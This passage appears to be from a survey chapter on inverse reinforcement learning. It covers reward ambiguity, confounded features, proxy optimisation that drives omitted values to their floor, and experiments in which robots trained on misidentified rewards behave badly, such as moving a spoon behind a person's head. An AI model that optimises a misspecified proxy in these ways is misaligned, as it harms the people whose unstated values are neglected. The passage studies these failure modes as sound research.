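The result is also more delicate than the rank suggests. In the model's equations, next period's capital is the sum of two features, investment and the capital left after depreciation. This period's capital is proportional to the capital left after depreciation, so this period's capital minus γ times next period's is a weighted sum of the features. It is also a shaping term, so adding it to the reward doesn't change behaviour. With 10% depreciation and a discount of 0.9, for example, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would lead to the same behaviour as 1, 1 and −1, although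 a firm with the first set would value its capital more and find investment more expensive. Changing how much productivity fluctuates doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the shaping term depends only on capital. The rank still comes out at 803, presumably because rounding capital to 20 levels makes the relation slightly inexact.

A yes-or-no test can't reveal a near miss of this kind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two environments pass the rank test for a free table, yet a reward with the wrong sign fits both experts almost perfectly. They propose measuring the angles between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. The wider the angles, the less an error in the estimated behaviour distorts the reward. Similarly, if some weighting of the features is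 almost a shaping term, the observer needs very accurate data to determine it.

### Matching features without finding the weights

Abbeel and Ng avoided having to find the right weights. For any policy π, they add up the discounted features that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The value of a policy under a linear reward is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same totals have the same value whatever the weights are. If the totals are within ε of each other and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the values differ by at most ε. A machine that matches the person's totals therefore does nearly as well as the person by the person's own standards, without anyone knowing what those standards are. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents feature matching as a practical way around the ambiguity of rewards.

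The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. When the widest margin has shrunk to ε, some mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the person's totals. The machine can draw one policy from this mixture at the start of each run, or the designer can inspect the collection and choose one.

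Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ when there are k features, it suffices to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of states doesn't appear. The observer has to estimate only k averages, and a standard inequality limits how far each one is likely to be off.

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. If we accept an error of 10% of the largest possible value and a 5% chance of failure, their bound requires about 100,000 demonstrations. With a separate feature for each of the 16,384 cells, it would require about 44 million. The bound is very conservative, since in the experiments a few demonstrations brought the machine close to the expert's performance. Methods that imitated the expert's actions directly needed far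 more. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) gives a bound for a related algorithm that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. That bound uses the largest error in any single feature, whereas Abbeel and Ng combine the errors in all of them.

The guarantee is about performance, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may not find the true reward. Gleave and Toyer note that many different weights generally produce the same feature totals. In the driving simulator, for example, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to imitate each style. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 when the driver avoided other cars and 0.234 when the driver tried to hit them. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting some of them. The learned policy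 collided about as often as the driver did, but its weight on collisions was 0.009, which slightly rewards crashing even though the driver was only ignoring the other cars.

Matching also ignores everything the features leave out. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that several policies can have the same feature totals. If two rooms are equally warm and only one has a view, a machine that matches only warmth may choose either.

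The units also matter. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, criticise the method for requiring the correct scale of every feature. Suppose the observer records warmth in units 100 times too large, so the warmth scores are 100 times too small. The true weight on warmth is then 100 times larger, and an error of ε in the totals may reduce the person's reward by 100ε.

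### Features that always occur together

In each of the house's two rooms, warmth and brightness have the same score, so the person's behaviour determines only that the two weights sum to 1. Each row of the table below fits the behaviour perfectly.

| Weight on warmth | Weight on brightness | Room 1 | Room 2 | Warm dark room | Cold bright room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
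| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −9 |

Statisticians call such features confounded. More demonstrations in the same house make the estimate of the sum of their weights more precise, but don't determine how that sum divides between the two features. The true reward is in the feasible set and both features are reasonable, but the observer still can't tell whether the person would like a warm, dark room.

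Settling the question would require seeing the person choose in a situation where the two features differ. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the observer can request demonstrations in several environments with different transitions and must decide which to use. It gives the first algorithms for this choice that have a guarantee on how many demonstrations they need to infer a transferable reward.

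Means and ends also tend to occur together. A person who walks down a corridor to reach the warm room is seen in the corridor every time they get warm, so an observer may infer that the corridor is itself rewarding. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small mistake of this kind can lead to very poor behaviour. In its main example, reaching the final goal brings a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The true reward for staying at an intermediate goal is −1 per step. If the inferred reward mistakenly assigns M/20 to the intermediate goal, a policy that maximises the average inferred reward stays there for ever and never reaches the final goal. The inferred reward ranks the two goals correctly and the mistake is small compared with M, but it does great harm because the agent can collect the mistaken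 reward at every step.

### Too many features, or too few

Adding more features to avoid leaving something out can bring back the free table. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for each state and action, the method can learn any reward. In the example above, all 100 dimensions would be free again. One feature per state gives a table with one entry per state, which still excludes the copying reward but no longer connects unvisited rooms to visited ones.

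This explains a remark by Cao and colleagues that seems to contradict the count. They write that replacing states by features "does not significantly change the problem considered". They are right if the reward can be any function of the features and the features distinguish all the states. For example, if every room has a slightly different temperature, a reward that can be any function of temperature can still assign any value to each room. The restriction comes from allowing only weighted sums of a few features, and a rich list of features with a flexible formula removes it.

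With too few features, the true reward is not among the candidates. The observer can sometimes notice this, because five weights can't reproduce most sets of 300 numbers, so wrong features usually leave no weights that fit a noisily rational policy exactly. But the misfit disappears when a missing feature always accompanies one on the list. If the person cares only about brightness and the observer's only feature is warmth, a weight of 1 on warmth fits the behaviour in the house perfectly. The observer will then wrongly predict that the person would enjoy a warm, dark room.

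Feature matching limits the loss in value when the features miss only a small part of the reward. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest remainder. If the remainder never exceeds 0.05 per step and the discount is 0.9, the extra loss in total value is at most 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1. The bound is weak when a missing feature has a large effect on the reward.

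The damage can be much worse if a machine maximises the incomplete reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose reward, which they call a proxy, includes only some of them. They assume that

- the person always prefers more of each attribute, and the proxy rises with each attribute it includes;
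- the attributes compete for limited resources, so that lowering one makes room to raise another;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the robot keeps optimising until the proxy gets as close to its highest possible value as it can.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an included one. The main theorem assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. Then, for any level of utility, the robot will push the person below it if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute, whatever weights it gives the others, so inferring those weights more accurately doesn't prevent it.

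For example, let a person's satisfaction be −e^(−warmth) − e^(−quiet), and let warmth and quiet add up to at most 10 because the heater is noisy. At 5 each, satisfaction is about −0.01. A robot whose reward function includes only warmth runs the heater until quiet reaches its floor. Satisfaction falls to about −20 if that floor is −3, and to about −22,000 if it is −10. If satisfaction were warmth plus quiet, the robot would do no harm, because each unit of added warmth would make up for a unit of lost quiet. The theorem excludes this case because the world could then change without limit and never leave the person less satisfied.

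Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Maximising revenue and engagement alone raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14, compared with 20 for an even split. The loss is limited because pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. The theorem's unlimited losses require that lowering a neglected attribute always frees resources.

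Most real robots don't optimise completely, and not everything that people value competes for the same resources, so the theorem is better evidence about the direction of the risk than about its size. In the model, utility can rise at first, until the losses from the neglected attributes outweigh the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can avoid the losses if the robot keeps the omitted attributes constant, but this requires the robot to protect things that nobody has told it about. Regularly replacing the proxy with one based on whatever currently matters most also works, as long as the robot changes the world slowly and wastes nothing.

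### Kernels, neural networks and priors

A list of features makes some rewards impossible, while a softer restriction only makes them improbable, so strong enough evidence can still support them. One such restriction is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are. States with high similarity are expected to have similar rewards. Suppose that rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any observation, and that the observer has learned that room 2 has a reward of 1. If a new room has a similarity of 0.9 to room 2, its expected reward is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. At a similarity of 0.1, the expected reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the observer has learned almost nothing about the new room. Using a kernel is equivalent to using a linear reward with a very long, sometimes infinite, list of features and a penalty on large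 weights, so choosing the kernel takes the place of choosing the list.

A typical reward network learns both features and weights. Its earlier layers compute features from the image or text, and its last layer computes their weighted sum. A large enough network can reproduce any table of rewards on a finite set of inputs, so its form doesn't rule out any reward on those inputs. In practice, the restriction comes from training, which finds some of the fitting rewards more easily than others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* studies learned features in a simpler setting, where the observer assumes only that the reward is built from a small number of unknown features. In one experiment, the true reward had two features, home and water, and the method recovered the features and weights together. The researchers had to align the recovered features with the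 true ones before comparing them, because suitable mixtures of the two features, with different weights, produce the same reward. Such a method can therefore find the right family of rewards without finding the features a person would name.

Enough data will outweigh a bad prior when the data can distinguish between the candidate rewards. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on the prior, however much data there is. No behaviour can distinguish rewards that differ only by a shaping term, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a rule that selects one convenient reward from each set of such rewards.

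In the house example, a seemingly neutral preference for small numbers leads to the same failure as the copying reward. Suppose the observer uses a free table for states and actions, with a prior that each of the four entries is probably close to zero and independent of the others. Among the rewards that fit the 71% behaviour, the most probable has the smallest sum of squares. It gives −0.47 for staying in room 1, 0.47 for staying in room 2, and almost nothing for moving in either direction. If an electrician swaps the wires of the "stay" and "move" buttons, a machine that maximises this reward ends up in the cold room for good.

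The result changes if the prior favors similar rewards for staying and moving in the same room. As the prior approaches certainty that the two rewards are equal, the most probable reward for both actions approaches −0.5 in room 1 and 0.5 in room 2, and the machine reaches the warm room after the wires are swapped. In that limit, the prior is a feature restriction. The observer had to supply the assumption that the person cares about which room they are in and not about which button they press.

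## Proofs about simplicity, more environments and human error

An observer who doesn't want to choose features can instead try to exclude degenerate rewards by using a general rule to pick a single reward from the feasible set, or by watching the same person in more environments. Both methods narrow the possibilities, but each relies on its own assumptions, and neither works if the observer must also infer what mistakes the person makes.

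### Rules that pick one reward

Ng and Russell's rule of widest separation has a second part, a preference for small rewards. As Amin and Singh restate it, the observer looks for the feasible reward that maximises

Σ (value of the observed action − value of the next best action) − λ · Σ |R(s)|,

with both sums running over all states. The first sum favours rewards under which the person would lose a lot by acting differently. The second is a penalty of strength λ, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The rewards also need an upper limit, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out, because otherwise multiplying a reward by a larger number could improve its score for ever. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called their preferences "natural heuristics".

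Suppose the house again has the third room, which the person never enters and would leave at once if they were in it. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the answer depends on λ.

| Penalty λ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.35 to 2.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour shows only that rooms 1 and 3 are no better than room 2. With a weak penalty, the rule also implies that the person hates a room they have never entered, and with a strong one it produces the zero reward again. The rule also allows rewards for pressing particular buttons. If the reward can depend on the action and there is no penalty, the rule gives 1 for pressing "stay" in room 2 of the two-room house and −1 for everything else. Once the electrician swaps the wires, a machine that maximises this reward presses "stay" in room 2, which sends the person to room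 1, then brings them back and repeats this for ever.

Amin and Singh tested the rule on mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes and a range of penalties, observing the whole policy in a single maze each time. Even with the best combination, the largest error in any square averaged more than 5.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes a less extreme choice, the average of a bounded part of the feasible set. In the two-room house, averaging all the feasible rewards between −1 and 1 gives (−1/3, 1/3). The gap between the rooms is a third of the gap under widest separation, but the limits on the reward still determine its size.

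Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), made the choice between patterns of behaviour. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature totals as the person's behaviour, and their method takes the most random one. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(w · features added up along the path).

Suppose a person starts in room 1 and spends, on average, 1.5 of the next two steps in the warm room. The four possible paths contain zero, one, one and two warm steps. The most random distribution with this average gives them probabilities of 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16, and the weight on warmth is about 1.1. The average would be the same if the person spent both steps in the warm room three times out of four and both in room 1 otherwise. The method doesn't assume such a pattern, because the average isn't evidence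 for one.

A weight of zero would make all four paths equally likely, with an average of one warm step, so the method excludes the zero reward here. However, it still requires a linear reward and hand-made features, according to slides from the University of Toronto. If brightness is also a feature, only the sum of the two weights matters, as before. Cao and colleagues study a later version of the method. When that version has a separate feature for every state and action, the copying reward and the true reward fit equally well, and the answer depends on where the search starts.

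Gleave and Toyer describe Bayesian IRL as giving some probability to every compatible reward that the prior allows, rather than picking a single one. This shows the observer how much remains uncertain. By 2022, researchers had demonstrated the method only in fairly simple environments.

### Watching the same person in several environments

Observing a person in a new environment can provide new evidence about their reward function. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, a person in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. They may care only about x, or they may also like a square y that lies on some of the paths. A maze with different walls can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose y is four steps away in the new maze, x is eleven, and the discount factor is 0.8. If the person goes to y, then y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x's.

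Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who controls every transition needs few experiments to place every state approximately on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one or move to the other. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state the same way. In each remaining state, the person then chooses between staying there for ever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. If someone in room 3 refuses a 50% chance of the best room but accepts a 75% chance, room 3 lies between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each further experiment halves this range for all the states together. For 10,000 states and an accuracy of 1% of the scale, about 35 experiments are enough.

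The result fixes the reward up to scale and a constant, without any features. The zero reward still fits every experiment, so the experimenter has to assume that the person isn't indifferent. Amin and Singh also consider such complete control of an environment unrealistic. For an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls, they propose always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. They prove that the number of experiments this needs is within a logarithmic factor of what the best possible plan needs. But even the best plan may leave much undecided if the available environments are too similar.

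Amin, Jiang and Singh study the less demanding goal of limiting the number of times a machine's behaviour surprises the person it acts for. The machine performs a series of tasks, and the person gives a demonstration only when surprised.

All these methods assume that a state has the same reward in every environment. In the mazes, this means a new wall doesn't change how much the person likes the square next to it, which would be false of someone who enjoys open space. The observer could make the walls part of the description of each state, but then two mazes would have no states in common, and the observer would learn nothing about one from a free table inferred from the other. To combine the observations, the observer has to decide which differences between situations the person doesn't care about, a decision that choosing features also involves.

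Behaviour at different discount rates can also provide evidence about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that noisily rational behaviour at two known discount rates can determine the reward up to a constant. In the house example, the three rewards that all produce the 71% behaviour at a discount of 0.9 lead to different behaviour at 0.5. Someone who likes the warm room would leave room 1 only 62% of the time, because the warmth comes later and counts for less. With the copying reward the figure stays at 71%, and for someone who enjoys walking out of room 1 it rises to 99%.

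In practice, the observer doesn't know the discount rates. Yao and colleagues prove that with the wrong rates, either no reward fits the behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and even that one may be false. They also show that a simple extension of Ng and Russell's rule can assign the same discount rate to people who behave differently, which leaves their behaviour unexplained. Their experiments were more encouraging because, with more than two people, only a narrow range of discount rates allowed any reward to fit.

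The people must also have the same reward function. One of Yao and colleagues' examples is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. Their model attributes this to differences in how far ahead the doctors look. If the doctors actually disagree about how bad each risk is, the model will attribute their behaviour to the wrong cause.

### When the observer doesn't know how the person plans

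People also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. A natural remedy is to infer the student's planner along with the reward. The planner is the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, including mistakes.

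Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that an irrational agent's reward cannot be inferred from its behaviour without further assumptions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, so behaviour rules out no reward if the planner can be anything. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

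*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the work, includes a proof of how much a machine could lose by acting in such ignorance. For any reward R, the best policy under its opposite, −R, is the worst one under R. So the machine's loss under R and its loss under −R always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, and one of them must be at least half that gap. In the house, let R be −1 in room 1 and 1 in room 2. Starting in room 1, the best policy is worth 8 and the worst −10, a gap of 18. A machine that takes the person to room 2 loses nothing under R and 18 under −R. A machine that tosses a coin at every step loses 9 under either reward, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

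Scientists usually reject far-fetched hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few lines of code can turn the behaviour into any of the first three pairs below, so these are among the simplest that fit. The table shows each pair in the house and the weight that would produce its reward if warmth were the only feature.

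| Planner | Reward | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | None |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | None |
| Plans ahead to get the most reward | 1 in the warm room, 0 in the cold one | 1 |
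| Plans ahead to get the least reward | −1 in the warm room, 0 in the cold one | −1 |

The fourth row is the sensible explanation. In the fifth, the person hates warmth and is as bad as possible at avoiding it. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that reversing both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite.

These results hold only for programming languages in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program, but they would already have to know which pair was sensible. It is only a conjecture that a sensible account of a real person is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that such an account would have to include many numbers, such as how far an irrelevant figure shifts the price someone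 will pay for chocolate or for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and sometimes in one person from one occasion to the next. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed person remains a problem.

### What features and assumptions about rationality each exclude

Restricting the reward to a weight on warmth rules out the copying reward in the second row and its negative in the third, but not the other rows. The first planner ignores the reward, so it fits with any weight, including zero. The reversed person remains because a set of linear rewards that allows the weights w normally also allows −w. The observer could require the weight on warmth to be positive, but this would assume part of the answer.

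Assuming that the person tends to choose better actions rules out the reversed person and the planner that ignores the reward, but not the copying reward, which makes the observed behaviour optimal. An observer with a free reward table therefore needs something like features to exclude the copying reward. Even with good features, the observer still needs an assumption about rationality to determine the sign of the weights.

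More environments can't replace the assumption about rationality, because the reversed person behaves exactly like the sensible one in every environment. In Amin and Singh's experiments, a reversed person would always move to the worse of two rooms, and the experimenter would conclude that the person's worst room was their best.

### An experiment with learned planners

Shah and colleagues tested how much an observer must assume about the planner. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a non-zero reward. Some of the simulated people were optimal, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. The observer had 8,000 demonstrations. It modelled the planner as a neural network and the rewards as a table with one free entry per square. The researchers then computed the best policy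 for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

| Assumption about the planner | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| None, except that it is the same in every grid | 2.6% |
| Perfectly optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Close to optimal, but adjusted to fit the behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards | 89.5% |

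With no further assumption, the inferred rewards were almost useless, and a second way of training the network did no better, at −3.9%. Representing the reward as a table with one entry per square rules out the copying reward, but that wasn't enough to make the inferred rewards useful. Starting the network close to optimal raised the result to 86.4%, a modest gain over assuming noisy rationality.

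The network also introduced error. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact formula for near-optimal planning earned 98.1%, about ten points more than the learned planners. But the same formula earned only 8.7% when the person was noisily rational, so an exact model that wrongly describes how the person plans can be far worse than a rough model learned from data.

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the true rewards the same and used each planner with its inferred rewards to predict what the person would do. For an optimal person, the version without further assumptions was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal. An observer who judged the two by their predictions would therefore have chosen the first, even though its rewards were useless to any other planner.

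The experiment used only simulated people, and each bias worked the same way in every grid, whereas real people may make different mistakes in different tasks. Shah said in an AXRP interview that the result depended mostly on finding the single best square. In a task where smaller rewards mattered more, the inferred rewards might have done worse.

In the same interview, Shah explained why a more detailed description of the world can hide mistakes. Suppose someone eats cake and wears a seat belt. Filan, the host, took the seat belt as evidence that the person cares about staying alive. Shah replied that an observer who assumes the person always acts optimally would conclude that they want to avoid violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. He said, "You can always inject more and more state variables to distinguish behaviours".

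A short list of features limits which behaviour a reward function can explain. Suppose a person gives up an hour of life for one unit of pleasure from cake, and puts up with one unit of discomfort from a seat belt to save a minute of life. If the only features are comfort and length of life, no positive weights make both choices optimal, so the observer has reason to suspect a mistake. If deaths from accidents and deaths from diet are separate features, the contradiction disappears. The longer list may be right, since some people do fear accidents more than illness, but behaviour alone can't show whether it is.

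### Replies and later work

People infer each other's goals every day, which seems to conflict with the theorem. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview, Shah suggested that people do this by assuming that others think the way they do. Shah isn't good at dancing but can infer that someone who does a lot of hip-hop enjoys it, because people tend to do what they like. He added that such inferences get worse across cultures. Mindermann and Armstrong similarly say that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. The disagreement is therefore less about the theorem than about how hard it is to write such assumptions down. Shah proposed assuming that people act close to optimally when the consequences are obvious, which would exclude the reversed person.

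Methods that infer biases successfully already contain assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a study in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's taste in restaurants and their planning mistakes together. The study considered only six planners, none of them reversed. They differed in whether the person gave in to temptation, foresaw doing so and knew which restaurants were open. Even so, some results left open whether the choices were very noisy or the person didn't foresee temptation, and weak preferences between restaurants could produce the same behaviour as noisy choices.

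An observer who knows what kind of mistakes a person makes can learn a lot from them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour which one they prefer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But the observer has to identify the type of mistake correctly. In the paper's simulations, treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could be worse than making no inference and keeping the prior.

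## Controlled experiments with missing, misleading and taught features

The proofs show which rewards an observer can't rule out, but not how often a robot with ordinary amounts of data infers a bad one. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer, so in most of the relevant experiments researchers write down a true reward, hide it from the robot and later compare it with the one the robot inferred. In others, they tell participants what to want and check whether the robot learns it. Both methods let researchers score the result, but nobody in these experiments has to work out what they want, as real users do.

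### A terrain the designer forgot

The theorem about omitted attributes describes a robot that optimises an incomplete reward exactly as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already tested a robot that treats the written reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted. The simulated world, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer writes a reward, called the proxy, that sends the robot to the target and favours dirt over grass. The robot then enters a new grid where 5% of the squares are lava, which the designer never considered.

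The method applies noisy rationality to the designer. Someone who truly wants the weights w is more likely to write down the proxy weights w̃ if the resulting behaviour scores well under w in the training grid:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average feature totals that a robot following w̃ collects there. From this, the robot works backwards to a probability for each candidate w. The training grid has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot knows no more about that weight than it did before it saw the proxy. It therefore samples several sets of weights that remain plausible and plans for the worst of them. If the sampled weights on lava run from −1 to 1, the robot acts as if lava were worth −1 and goes around it.

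In another version, the robot had two sensors that both identified the terrain correctly during training. In the new grid, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The two sensors' features were confounded in training, like warmth and brightness in the house, so the proxy did not determine how much weight each should get. A robot that followed the proxy literally could head for the lava. The cautious robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

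Both versions give the robot a feature that can register lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a harder version in which each terrain produced 50 noisy sensor readings and no single feature represented lava. When the proxy was a weighted sum of the raw readings, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The labels discarded the information in the raw readings that distinguished lava from everything else.

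Planning for the worst case also means that adding a constant to a feature can change the robot's choice, which it normally would not. Suppose one feature scores 2 on the left path and 1 on the right, and its weight may be 1 or −1. The worst cases are −2 and −1, so the robot goes right. If the designer subtracts 2 from both scores, the worst cases become 0 and −1, and the robot goes left. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference point, and the average feature totals from the training grid worked best.

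The experiment involved no human designers, since the researchers picked the proxies themselves or drew them at random. The robot's caution is also indiscriminate, because it avoids anything it has no evidence about, whether that is lava or a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would eventually have to ask the designer about such things.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

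Inverse Reward Design deals with a feature that never varied in training. A different problem arises when a person tries to tell the robot about something for which it has no feature. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) gave a robot arm a way to detect this. They relied on the fact that when a feature is missing, the person's input usually fits poorly with every reward function the robot can represent.

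They measured the misfit with β, the coefficient for how reliably a person picks the better option. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the weights. The estimate is high if some weighting makes the person's movements look nearly optimal, and low if they look random under every weighting. A low estimate may mean that the person cares about something that isn't on the list of features.

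Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for the distances to the table and the laptop, but none for the distance to the person. When the researchers asked participants to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations produced the right weights and a high β. When they asked participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low under every weighting, as it should be when the relevant feature is missing.

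The researchers then kept the start and end of the arm's path the same but had participants begin in a different position, so that some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From one of those paths, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The test therefore fails, as the theory predicts, when a missing feature accompanies a known one. Other participants passed close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, though it still leaned towards that conclusion.

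β can also be low when the robot has the right feature but people don't move the way that feature favours. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's feature favoured lowering it to table height at once and keeping it there. A single demonstration therefore looked suboptimal under that feature. More evidence is needed to tell whether a low estimate comes from a careful person with a concern the robot's features leave out or from a careless person with no such concern.

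For corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves, Bobu and colleagues derived a formula that is quick enough to use during the task:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, λ is the cost of effort, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Suppose the person pushes with a squared force of 10. If a squared force of 9 would have been enough, the gap between the two is 1. If 2 would have been enough, the gap is 8 and β is an eighth as large, which suggests that most of the push was meant to correct something other than those features. The lower β is, the less the robot changes its weights.

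In a further study, 12 new participants corrected a robot arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at an angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks and lacked it in the other half. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one that learned from every push. When the feature was present, the two did equally well. Participants reported less unwanted learning when the robot estimated β, but they didn't report that it understood them or completed the task any better. This is reasonable, because ignoring a push it could not interpret did not teach the robot what the person wanted.

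### Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

The standard check on a reward learned from comparisons is whether it predicts comparisons it was not trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a reward can do this almost perfectly and still produce useless behaviour. They used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they used a true reward to label 52,326 pairs of movements. They trained a neural network on these labels, then trained one robot to maximise the network's score and another to maximise the true reward.

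| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots failed because they were maximising the wrong reward, not because they were poorly trained. In feeding, the learned reward gave an average score of 277 to the robot trained on it and 124 to the robot trained on the true reward. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks.

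The feeding task shows how the error arises. Let d be the distance of the spoon in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward falls as |d| grows. Nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, where d and |d| are equal, so a reward of −d fits the comparisons as well as −|d| does. But −d keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Held-out comparisons could not reveal the error because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training data. In the terms of the earlier proofs, d and |d| were confounded, and maximising the reward took the robot to states where they differ.

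In the reaching task, the misleading features were the speeds of the arm's joints. Fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs that played no part in the true reward. Reaching improved greatly, and the more irrelevant inputs they left in, the worse the robot did. Removing irrelevant inputs helped little in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the position of the spoon, which the true reward depends on.

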